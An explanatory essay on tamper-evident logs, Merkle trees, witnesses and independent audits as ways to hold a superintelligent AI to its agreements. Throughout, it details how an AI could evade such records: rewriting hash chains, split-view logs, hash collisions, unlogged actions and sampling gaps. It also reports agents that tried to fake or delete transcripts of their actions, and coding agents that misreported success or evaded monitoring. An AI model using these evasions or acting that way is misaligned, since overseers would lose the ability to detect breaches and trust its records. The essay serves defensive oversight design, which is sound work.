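# Tamper-evident logs and after-the-fact audit as substitutes for proof that an AI will keep its agreements

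## What logs and audits are meant to replace

Tamper-evident logs and after-the-fact audits are a proposed way to hold an AI to its agreements when nobody can prove in advance that it will keep them. Commerce works in a similar way. Nobody can prove that a company will honour its contracts next year, so the law requires it to keep books, auditors check them, and courts award damages when someone finds a breach.

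The hardest case is an agreement between humans and a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose the AI promises to run only in agreed data centres and to build no successor without consent, and humans promise in return to keep it running and give it resources for its own projects. The humans then need a way to tell whether the AI will keep its side. Good behaviour so far is weak evidence, because an AI that means to break the terms later has good reason to keep them until then. Interviews help little when the AI is much cleverer than the interviewer. A mathematical proof would be better than either, and computer science has a well-developed theory of how a weak party can check the claims of a strong one.

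### What a proof certifies

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the *interactive proof*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier should accept a true statement, and should reject a false one with high probability no matter what the prover does.

A standard illustration uses two balls and a colour-blind verifier. The prover claims that one ball is red and the other green, but they look the same to the verifier. The verifier hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover answers correctly every time. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. A long run of correct answers therefore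 convinces the verifier of a difference she cannot see. However, she learns only that the balls differ in colour now, not that they will still differ later, since somebody could repaint them.

A 1992 theorem established that proofs of this kind exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. Chen and colleagues note that compact proofs based on the same idea are already widely used in practice.

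Researchers have begun to apply such proofs to AI models. A customer who pays for answers from a named model cannot see whether the provider ran a cheaper one instead. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights, its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing words. The provider then attaches to an answer a proof that a computation consistent with this commitment generated this answer to this request. For a small model of 0.6 billion parameters, producing a proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, while checking one takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Proving also takes much longer than checking in older systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to verify for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable*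 (2026) reports proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model that take 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and word-piece than zkLLM's, though part of the gain comes from faster hardware and, unlike zkLLM, Sable does not hide the model's weights.

The lasting obstacle is therefore likely to be what the proofs cover, rather than their expense. Song expressly excludes the case in which the model strategically cuts its reasoning short, and also the truth of what outside tools report to it. Even a flawless version would certify only which model produced an answer, not whether the answer was honest or what the same model will do next week. Proofs of this kind certify a past computation or, like the trick with the balls, a state that holds at the time of checking.

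### Why future conduct is out of reach

A promise covers requests, offers and emergencies that do not exist yet, and a superintelligence's own actions would help to shape them, so there is no finished computation to certify. One could instead try to prove a statement about every possible input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) sets out the classical obstacle, Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A proof about one particular program is still possible, especially if its builders designed the program with the proof in mind. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be verifiable at one instant, although the work may be hopelessly long.

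The system can change later, however, if its developers retrain it or it rewrites itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic gate can examine each proposed change and admit exactly the improvements. The proof uses a candidate program that runs a copy of the gate on the program's own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Letting the gate use randomness and err up to a third of the time does not help.

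The theorem rules out a gate that is both safe and permissive. A gate that refuses every change is safe, and humans might be content with something close to that. Moser and colleagues also recover guarantees for gates that test each candidate for a limited time and consider a limited number of candidates. Those guarantees hold only relative to the limited test, though, and they also construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score while true performance falls. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) states the tension in terms of probability. Over an endless run of modifications, the probabilities of admitting a dangerous one must have a finite sum, while the probabilities of admitting a useful one must add up without limit. A gate that fails the first condition lets dangerous changes accumulate, and one that fails the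 second brings improvement to a halt.

Freezing the system would avoid all this but would mean giving up any improvements. Even then, an AI that promised never to modify itself could write a new AI and let that one act, and a proof about the first program would not apply to the second.

A proof also needs precise definitions of the agreement's terms. People understand "Do not seize power" well enough to argue about it, but a proof needs a definition that settles every case in advance, including those nobody has thought of. It would have to settle, for example, whether the rule forbids buying half the world's new computing chips at market price, or persuading a million voters a day by honest argument. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of specification and verification for AI agents, found that formal translations of ordinary-language rules are usually well formed but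 often do not mean what the original rule meant, so a proof built on them can give false assurance. As *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues, writing out principles for the AI to follow moves the problem into the specification rather than removing it.

A proof can sometimes call on human judgment where a definition is incomplete. Classical interactive proofs assume a computation defined in full mathematical detail, which human judgment is not. Chen and colleagues therefore treat it as an *oracle*, a box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. No proof system can handle such boxes efficiently in general, because if a result depends on every answer, the verifier must check every answer. Their own protocols work when a few wrong answers would not change the result, since spot checks are then enough. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*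 (2026) instead has the verifier save a snapshot of the AI, return it to that earlier state and continue from there. This requires control of the machine on which the AI runs, which humans bargaining with a free-acting superintelligence might not have. Both schemes also check only a particular computation and its output.

### The exception for fixed code

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement. If the proof covers every input, it holds for future inputs too, as long as the program doesn't change. The method used to be very slow. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about twenty person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude, in a joint project with the firm Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source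 libraries.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project used *fuzz harnesses*, small test programs that the libraries' maintainers already keep, which feed a library random data to try to make it crash. The project compiled each harness and its library into one executable and automatically generated the theorem that the executable never crashes. Claude wrote a proof, and an independent proof checker checked it. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. The project penalised and logged patches so that Claude would gain nothing by rewriting a program until it trivially could not crash. The work covered 239 entry points and found hundreds of bugs. Each theorem holds for every input below 64 megabytes, for single-threaded programs on a processor design called RISC-V.

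Nobody has to trust Claude for any of this, because the checker would reject a faulty proof. Lim and colleagues write that people must still trust that the theorem expresses what they mean by correct behaviour, that the mathematical model of the processor and operating system matches the real ones, and that the proof checker and the computer it runs on are sound. Lim and colleagues worry most about the wording of the theorem. In an example they constructed, a library function copies data from a stream, and the harness calls it once. The proof is correct, but the theorem covers only that single call. If a client calls the function twice, asking for 40 bytes each time from a stream of 64, the library reads 16 bytes beyond the end of the data.

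Verified code can still do much to constrain an AI. A second project, described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists properties worth proving about the infrastructure around AI systems, including that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that limits on copying data out hold under all conditions. It adds that verification cannot eliminate every risk.

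Proving that an AI will keep its agreements is much harder than proving that a program never reads outside its memory. The memory proof needs only a short formal statement about one program and one machine. Keeping an agreement concerns effects on the world, so the mathematical model would have to include the people and institutions that the AI deals with as well as a processor. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) states that a proof depends on a property, a model, a set of assumptions, and a match between the formal object and the system in use. People can supply all of these for a software library, but nobody knows how to write down the property or the model for a superintelligence acting in the world.

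### Record, audit, attribution, sanction, and time

With logs and audits, humans let the AI act without first requiring certainty that it will keep its agreements. They record what it does, examine the record afterwards and punish breaches. This works only if the record captures the breach, an audit finds it, the breach can be attributed to a named party, that party is sanctioned, and all of this happens in time. For example, if an AI has agreed to run only in certain data centres but secretly rents computers elsewhere, there must be a record of the rental, and auditors must find it and trace it to the responsible party soon enough for a sanction to work.

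The rental has to appear in a *log*, a record of events in the order they happened. A log that the AI could quietly rewrite would be worthless, so designers make it *tamper-evident*, which means that a check will reveal later edits, deletions or reorderings but won't prevent them. This usually relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a logging system of this sort for AI agents, with a typical delay of under 1.3 milliseconds per action. The system treats the agent as untrusted and relies on a small core program to check and record the agent's actions. Humans then have to trust ordinary software instead of a mind. Formal verification works best on ordinary software, although Zhang leaves the machine-checked proof of the core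 program to future work.

An *audit* compares the recorded conduct with the agreed terms. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, holds that a claim about an agent can be audited only once people have fixed the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" can't be audited because it leaves these unspecified. Vague terms make an audit harder too, but less so than a proof, because an auditor has to classify only the events that occurred, while a proof needs a definition that correctly sorts every possible course of events. An auditor can decide that a particular rental through a shell company broke the agreement without having a general theory of evasion.

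*Attribution* ties the breach to a particular party. The renter might have been the AI, a copy of it, a different AI using its account, or a human employee. A *sanction* is the loss the violator suffers once the breach is proved, and its size depends on what the violator values. A fine is no loss to an AI that has no use for money, but ending a project it cares about may be a severe one.

Punishing a violation takes time, because somebody has to notice the rental, establish who was behind it, reach a judgment and carry it out while the violator is still within reach. For most breaches, delay only weakens the penalty. The exception is a *decisive action*, a violation that, if it succeeds, removes everyone else's power to punish it, as a successful coup does among humans.

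A chain of this kind works by deterrence rather than prevention. *Prevention* stops a violation or makes it impossible, whatever the AI wants, as when a verified access control refuses a command. *Deterrence* leaves the violation possible but makes it unattractive. Before the act, the log and the audit can influence the AI only through its own forecast of what would follow, so they deter it only if it expects discovery to be likely enough and minds the penalty enough. The two can overlap. An audit that catches the secret rental in its first hour may allow humans to cut the machines off and prevent the rest of the breach.

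## How a log makes edits detectable

An auditor who searches the log for the secret rental needs to know that nobody has deleted the entry recording it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes an incident from 2026 in which AI models escaped their isolation during security tests at OpenAI, and about 700 agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of what they had done. An ordinary log file offers little protection against such tampering, because whoever controls the machine can edit the file.

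### A chain of four entries

The simplest remedy is a *hash chain*, a log in which every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose an AI's log has four entries:

1. Start a training run in data centre A.
2. Rent 500 machines through a shell company.
3. Copy the model to the rented machines.
4. Send the weekly report.

Entries 2, 3 and 4 each also contain the hash of the entry before. The hash of entry 4 is the *head* of the chain. Each hash covers the whole entry, including the earlier hash, so the head depends on every entry in the chain. In symbols, the head after n entries is Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁ ‖ Xₙ), where H is the hash function, Xₙ is the nth entry's own content, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

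Now the AI changes entry 2 to "Rent 500 machines from an approved supplier". This changes the hash of entry 2, but entry 3 still contains the old one. The AI can repair the mismatch by putting the new hash into entry 3, but that changes the hash of entry 3, and so on down the chain.

| Entries the AI rewrites | Hashes that change | What an auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hash of entry 2 | Entry 3 contains a hash that does not match entry 2 |
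| 2 and 3 | Hashes of entries 2 and 3 | Entry 4 contains a hash that does not match entry 3 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4 | The entries match one another, but the head differs from the old one |

A computer can rewrite all three entries in a fraction of a second and leave a consistent log. Only someone outside who kept the old head can detect the change. The same is true of cutting entries off the end, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. A hash chain on a machine that the AI controls therefore does little to expose edits until a copy of the head is stored elsewhere.

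The auditor must also hash the same bytes as the logger. Brömme points out that two systems can record the same event differently, for example with the fields in another order, and get different hashes. Designers therefore fix one exact format in advance. Otherwise a difference in format would look like tampering, and an AI could pass off real tampering as a difference in format.

### A tree of eight entries

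A hash chain is slow to check because, to show that an old entry belongs under today's head, the log's owner has to supply everything in between. A *Merkle tree* shortens the check. With eight entries, the owner first hashes each one to get h1 to h8. The owner then hashes these in pairs, so h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and h34, h56 and h78 are made the same way. Another round of pairing gives h1234 and h5678, and the hash of those two is the *root*.

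Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The owner sends entry 3 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then computes:

- h3 from entry 3
- h34 from h3 and h4
- h1234 from h12 and h34
- the root from h1234 and h5678

If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, entry 3 is third in the log. This is an *inclusion proof*. To substitute a different entry 3 undetected, the owner would need to find a second input with the same hash at some step, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

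Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. The number of hashes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, so a proof takes 3 hashes for eight entries and 27 for 80 million. Zhang's system for AI agents produces 448-byte inclusion proofs for a log of 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a tree of this sort on a log of 80 million events. They took four days of records from eleven computers at Rice University, about four million events, and repeated them twenty times. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took 3,100 bytes with the tree, while a hash chain would need 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. The tree's proofs are larger than the 540 bytes that twenty-seven 20-byte hashes would fill because they also cover the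 path to the newest entry, and each point in the tree can carry extra data about the events beneath it.

That extra data lets an auditor search the log without reading all of it. In one example, the events are payments, and each point in the tree carries the largest payment beneath it. An auditor who asks for every payment above $6 receives those payments and a proof that none is missing. The proof shows that each branch the owner left out has a maximum of $6 or less. The maxima go into the hashes, so the owner cannot change one without changing the root. An auditor could search for large computer rentals in the same way. But the designers must choose the searchable properties when they create the log, so this kind of search won't help with evasion that nobody foresaw.

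### Proving that the old log is the start of the new one

An inclusion proof applies to a single root, but a log gets a new root with every entry. The owner could publish the root of a log that contains the rental, and the next day publish the root of a log that doesn't. Each root would still support valid inclusion proofs for the entries in its own log. The auditor therefore also needs a *consistency proof*, which shows that the new log begins with all the old log's entries in the same order.

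Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had three entries, and the log now has eight. The auditor can check that the first three entries are unchanged using four hashes: h12, h3, h4 and h5678. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the auditor first treats places 4 to 8 as empty, computes a root from h12 and h3, and checks that it equals the old root. The auditor then computes a root from all four hashes and checks that it equals the new one. If both match, the two logs must have the same first three entries, because h12 and h3 went into both calculations. The auditor does this without reading any entries, and can then discard the old root and keep the new one.

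These proofs protect the log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an owner who knows nobody will check a particular root is free to tamper with the entries under it. They suggest that auditors can save effort by checking a random sample, since an owner who tampers regularly will almost certainly get caught. But an AI that means to break an agreement might need to tamper only once. If auditors check one root in a hundred, an owner who tampers with 500 roots has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, while an owner who tampers with one has a 99% chance.

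Auditors of a superintelligence should therefore check every root, which would be practical. Crosby and Wallach's prototype, running on a desktop computer from 2007, produced at least 10,000 consistency proofs per second for recent events and added 1,750 new events per second. Signing the new root took most of the time needed to add an event.

### Protecting entries from before a takeover

A machine can also protect its earlier log entries while it has no contact with outsiders. A log has *forward integrity* if someone who seizes the machine cannot secretly alter the entries written before the seizure. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and separately Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, developed ways to achieve this in the late 1990s.

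The machine starts with a secret key, K1, and a trusted party elsewhere keeps a copy. The machine uses K1 to compute a tag, a short code that nobody can produce without the key, for entry 1. It then hashes K1 to get K2 and erases K1. It tags entry 2 with K2, hashes K2 to get K3, erases K2, and so on.

An intruder who takes over just after entry 100 finds only K101. Hashing it repeatedly gives K102 and all later keys, but nobody can feasibly reverse the hash to recover the earlier ones. If the intruder edits entry 60, its tag will be wrong, and the trusted party can detect this by recomputing the keys from K1. The intruder can still cut off the last few entries, so the trusted party also needs to know how many entries to expect.

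Nothing protects entries written after the takeover, because the intruder has the keys for them and can give false entries valid tags. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) acknowledge that their logging system for AI agents has the same limit. It cannot guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker fully controls the computer.

Forward integrity suits a machine that is trustworthy at first and compromised later. An AI that runs its own logger from the first day already has K1, so it could forge the whole log. In the version above, the trusted party also has K1 and could do the same. If that party is a human government, the AI has little reason to accept the log as evidence of whether humans kept their side of the agreement. Versions with public-key signatures avoid this second problem, because the key for checking a tag cannot produce one.

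Crosby and Wallach never trust the log's owner. They assume only that whoever reports an event does so correctly and immediately passes the resulting root to the auditors, at least one of whom is honest. Even this is a lot to assume if the AI reports its own actions, because auditors cannot check an event that never reaches the log.

### Two histories for two readers

In a *split-view attack*, a log's owner deceives people without editing anything, by keeping two logs from the start. The AI might show human inspectors a log whose second entry is an approved rental, and show the company that supplied the machines a log whose second entry is the real rental. Each reader receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because each sees only the roots of one version.

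The readers can expose the attack by comparing roots. If the owner signed two different roots for a log of eight entries, the two signatures together prove the deception to anyone. Crosby and Wallach propose that readers pass roots on to one another, or that the owner publish them where everybody sees the same thing, such as in a newspaper. Once the owner has split the log, no consistency proof can lead from one branch to the other, so the owner has to prevent the two groups of readers from ever comparing roots.

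Bindschaedler and colleagues' system puts each batch of actions into a Merkle tree, hashes the root together with the previously published value, and publishes the resulting 32 bytes on a public blockchain. With batches of 100, publication costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions, and the system adds about 48 microseconds to each action. In their tests, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split, with no false alarms. One would expect this, because any change to an entry changes its hash. The tests provide little evidence about an attacker who takes over the computer before the next publication, when no hash of the latest actions exists outside it yet.

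A *witness* is an independent party that keeps or co-signs the log's current root. Before co-signing a new root, a witness requires a consistency proof linking it to the last root it signed, so an honest witness never signs two branches. Readers can refuse any root that lacks enough signatures. Suppose there are ten witnesses and readers require seven signatures. Two branches would need fourteen signatures, so at least four witnesses must have signed both, and the owner would have to corrupt all four. A higher threshold means the owner must corrupt more witnesses, but it also makes the log easier to stop. With seven required, four witnesses can block every new root by refusing to sign.

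Zhang's system does not yet have such outside comparison. Its threat model also excludes an attacker who fully controls the computer and could stop the logger, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. A superintelligence might well gain that control, and the witnesses' copies of the old root would then be the main evidence that it had rebuilt the tree.

### If signatures fail

Crosby and Wallach assume that no attacker can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. A superintelligence might learn to do either, and each would do different damage.

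A *digital signature* is made with a private key and checked with a public one. An attacker who can work out the private key from the public one can sign anything in the owner's name. The attacker could then forge an entry to frame the AI, and the AI could disown a genuine entry by blaming a forger. Two conflicting signed roots would no longer prove who was behind a split view. But the hashes would still work, so nobody could change an old entry under a root that witnesses already hold. The log would still be good evidence of what it contained at a given time, but weaker evidence of who wrote it.

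RSA is one of the oldest and most widely used schemes for signatures and encryption. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor the product can derive the private key. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude, which adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

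RSA keys in use today usually have at least 2,048 bits. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers such keys still out of reach of ordinary computers. By the usual formula for the fastest published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. RSA-896 was factored through better engineering of a known method, so the result is only modest evidence about what a superintelligence could do to the longer keys in use today.

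In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public, and did not disclose their methods or name the schemes. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which aims to withstand future quantum computers.

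Many logs sign their roots with 256-bit elliptic curves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the wording of the NSA's advice that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might serve as a stopgap. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used an older kind of signature, and they recommended replacing it with a 224-bit elliptic-curve scheme, which now looks doubtful as well.

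Log operators can switch to post-quantum signatures, but AI models have begun to attack those too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use, and humans mostly managed the project and checked computations.

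In November, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm against *module lattices*, the mathematical structures behind the standard post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) judges the attack nowhere near practical in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA. CIRG expects improvements to the attack, though it is unclear whether they will ever threaten keys of the sizes in use. It encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can quickly replace any one scheme.

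A log can also take the more conservative option of signing its roots with SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that the US standards body NIST standardised in 2024. The scheme's security rests on hash functions alone, and the log already depends on a hash function, so using it adds no separate mathematical problem for a superintelligence to solve. Each signature takes up several kilobytes, but a log can save space by signing roots only at intervals.

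### If hashes fail

A broken hash function would do more damage, because it could let the AI change old entries undetected. How much it could change depends on the kind of break. The worst is an easy way to find a *second preimage*, a different input with the same hash as a given one. The AI could then replace any old entry, and every root and proof would still verify.

Finding a *collision*, which is any two inputs with the same hash, is easier because the attacker may choose both. For a 256-bit hash function without special weaknesses, trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts on an ordinary computer, compared with about 2²⁵⁶ for a second preimage. A collision doesn't let the AI replace an entry somebody else wrote, but the AI may write many of the entries itself. It could prepare two rental contracts with the same hash, one permitted and one forbidden, then log the forbidden one and show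 auditors the permitted one later. The logger can make this harder by adding a random number to each entry after the AI has submitted it, so the AI doesn't control the whole input.

Hash functions have failed before. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used SHA-1, although they recommended a stronger function. Cryptographers began publishing theoretical attacks on SHA-1 in 2005, and researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first collision in 2017, so log owners had twelve years to switch. A superintelligence that learned to break today's hash functions would have good reason to hide it, and log owners might get no warning.

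NIST continues to approve SHA-256, the function that Zhang's and many other logs use, as Brömme noted in September 2026. But nobody has proved that SHA-256 is secure. People trust it because skilled attackers have failed to break it in more than twenty years of trying, which is weaker evidence that it would withstand a far more capable attacker. AI has also made progress against cryptography that, like SHA-256, relies on many rounds of scrambling rather than on an algebraic problem. Along with the attack on HAWK, Anthropic reported a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, though it did not affect any production system.

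### Why witnesses should keep full copies

Witnesses can still help if signatures or hashes fail, depending on what they keep. If a witness keeps only the 32-byte root, an AI that can find second preimages could rewrite the history so that it still matches the root. A witness that keeps a full copy of the entries can compare it with the current log byte by byte, which requires no cryptography. The full copy also preserves the entries if the AI deletes the log, whereas the root would show only that something is missing.

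Full copies of the log are affordable. Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype handles 10,500 events per second when other computers do the signing. At that speed, a log grows by about 1.1 terabytes a week, which fits on a single hard disk. A log that also keeps the AI's full messages and files would be larger. Witnesses could store only some of those, but a superintelligence might then hide its evasion in the parts they leave out.

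Copies also help against forged signatures. If a witness received a root directly from the log's owner in March and kept a record of the delivery, the owner cannot plausibly claim that someone forged it after breaking the signature scheme in June. If witnesses hear of a weakness in a hash function early enough, they can hash their copies again with a stronger one. They can also use two unrelated hash functions from the start, so that a forger has to defeat both with the same false entry.

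A superintelligence might find it easier to break into the witnesses' computers than to break SHA-256. It would then have to alter every copy in the same way, including any on write-once disks with no network connection. Offline copies are only as recent as the last delivery. An AI that controls the logging machine can rewrite any entries the witnesses haven't collected yet, so they need to collect new ones often.

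## What the log misses and what auditors miss

Witnesses can preserve only the entries they receive. If the AI rents 500 machines and never logs the rental, every hash and signature will still verify and every witness's copy will match, but the log will not show the rental. A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed its entries, and *completeness* if every relevant event has an entry. Hash chains and Merkle trees protect only integrity. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system, which cannot ensure that all events reach the recorder.

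### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that signatures cannot close this gap. The proof assumes that the audited party writes and signs its own log, and that it may leave out actions but never invents them. Other records come from independent writers, such as the operators of a mail gateway, who accurately record whatever passes through their systems. An auditor reads the records and judges a claim to be supported, contradicted or undecidable. A rule for choosing the verdict is *sound* if it never labels a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted.

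An auditor might check the claim that the AI rented computers only from approved suppliers in March. In one possible history, the AI made two approved rentals and logged both. In another, it also made a forbidden rental and didn't log it. The two logs are identical, so a rule based only on the log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the AI made the forbidden rental, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Stronger signatures or more witnesses wouldn't help, because the AI signs the same two entries and the witnesses keep the same root in both histories.

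An AI that keeps every term is in the same position, since its own log can never be enough for a verdict of "supported". If it wants humans to be able to tell it apart from a cheat, it has a reason to welcome records it does not control.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting one. One authenticated record of a forbidden rental contradicts the claim about March, even if half the other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence that rules out unrecorded violations. But some breaches consist of an absence, such as a missing permission, and an auditor can show such a breach only if the record that should hold the permission is complete for that period.

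Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. An authorisation server records each approval, with the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A mail gateway, run by another team, separately records every delivery.

For one email in March, the agent's log, the server's log and the gateway's log agree, so that email met the policy. A second email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no approval, so this one email contradicts the firm's claim about the whole month. For a third email, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour. The verdict is "undecidable", because a person may have given an approval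 that no surviving record contains.

An agent's log may list three emails and pass every cryptographic check even though the email gateway recorded four. Comparing the two records reveals the discrepancy, but it doesn't prove that the agent broke its agreement, because a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account.

The firm and its auditors could agree in advance to treat a missing record as a violation. The AI would then have good reason to look after its records, but humans who controlled the storage could frame it by deleting them. The rule also works only where people know that a record should exist. Anyone can see that an hour is missing from a server's log, but an unlogged rental leaves no gap.

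An independent record can support a claim only if every relevant action has to pass through a point where somebody records it. This is realistic for a firm's email. For the secret rental, auditors could check the supplier's sales ledger, the bank's record of the payment or the data centre's electricity meter. These are useful because the AI would have to corrupt or deceive several unrelated parties to hide the rental from all of these records. However, none of them covers computers that the AI builds for itself, and it is a strong assumption that independent parties will keep accurate records if a superintelligence can deceive them or break into their systems.

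### An experiment with false logs

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what a hash chain and an independent record each reveal when a log is false from the start. It studies *harnesses*, the programs that run a language model as an agent. A harness passes messages to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and usually writes the only record of the run.

The researchers added a hash chain to the logs of a coding harness called aider and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified every time, which was predictable because a false entry still has a valid hash. An independent ledger exposed all 28 false records.

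A separate process kept that ledger at two points that a harness can't avoid. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, and every program start and file change on the computer. A mechanical check then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission, and anything found only in the record was an invention or a rewriting.

Falsehoods that the researchers had planted themselves were fairly easy to catch. In a harder test, they fixed the rules of comparison before running another company's model 84 times. The checks detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented text raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. With only 84 records, that check's actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

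The comparison also uncovered omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one action at a time. If the model requests several at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its records lacked actions the model had requested, though each record looked complete. Auditors of an AI would therefore find accidental gaps as well as deliberate ones, and would have to tell them apart. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

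Recording at two points proved important when the researchers made a harness deceive the model as well. In 14 runs, a small program changed the result of any failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or the ledger of messages. A test failed in 11 of those runs, and the ledger of programs revealed the false result each time because it had recorded the failure.

The researchers then gave a model the rules of comparison and asked it to write inventions that would escape them. The model found one weakness, and after the researchers fixed it, the model failed in all 50 further attempts. This is encouraging evidence about current models, but a superintelligence might find weaknesses that no current model can, and it would have no reason to report them.

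These results depend heavily on confinement. In the 84-run test, each harness worked inside a closed network whose only exit led through the recording process, and no task lasted longer than seven minutes. The study is strong evidence that an independent record exposes a false log when everything passes through that record, but it provides little evidence about an AI that can act through unrecorded channels.

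### Finding one bad entry in a million

Suppose the log is complete and contains an entry for the secret rental. Somebody still has to find it. If a fraction f of the entries are violations and an auditor checks k entries at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Each checked entry is clean with probability 1 − f, and the auditor finds nothing only if all k are clean.

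Sampling works well for catching misbehavior that recurs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. At a 2% rate, an auditor has an 87% chance of finding a case by checking 100 random sessions and a 95% chance by checking 149.

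Like the sampling of roots, checking a sample of log entries is unlikely to catch a single violation. If one entry in 1,000,000 records a breach and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of finding it is 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 950,000 entries.

Auditors are more likely to catch a breach if they check every entry of a dangerous kind, such as large rentals and copies of the model, and sample only the rest. This helps as long as the breach falls into a category they thought of. They should also choose their random sample only after witnesses hold the log's root, so that the AI can't know which entries will escape inspection while it can still change them.

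AI readers make it possible to examine every entry, but a reader can still miss a violation in an entry it examines. If a reader recognises a violation with probability r, the chance of detecting at least one of k violations when a fraction f of entries is examined becomes 1 − (1 − rf)ᵏ. For a single violation in a fully examined log, that chance is r.

Dai and colleagues measured something close to r. They carefully left out, rewrote or invented one item in each of 115 records. They then asked three AI models and a panel of people whether each record had been altered. The readers had only the record, a failing test from before the run and the final code.

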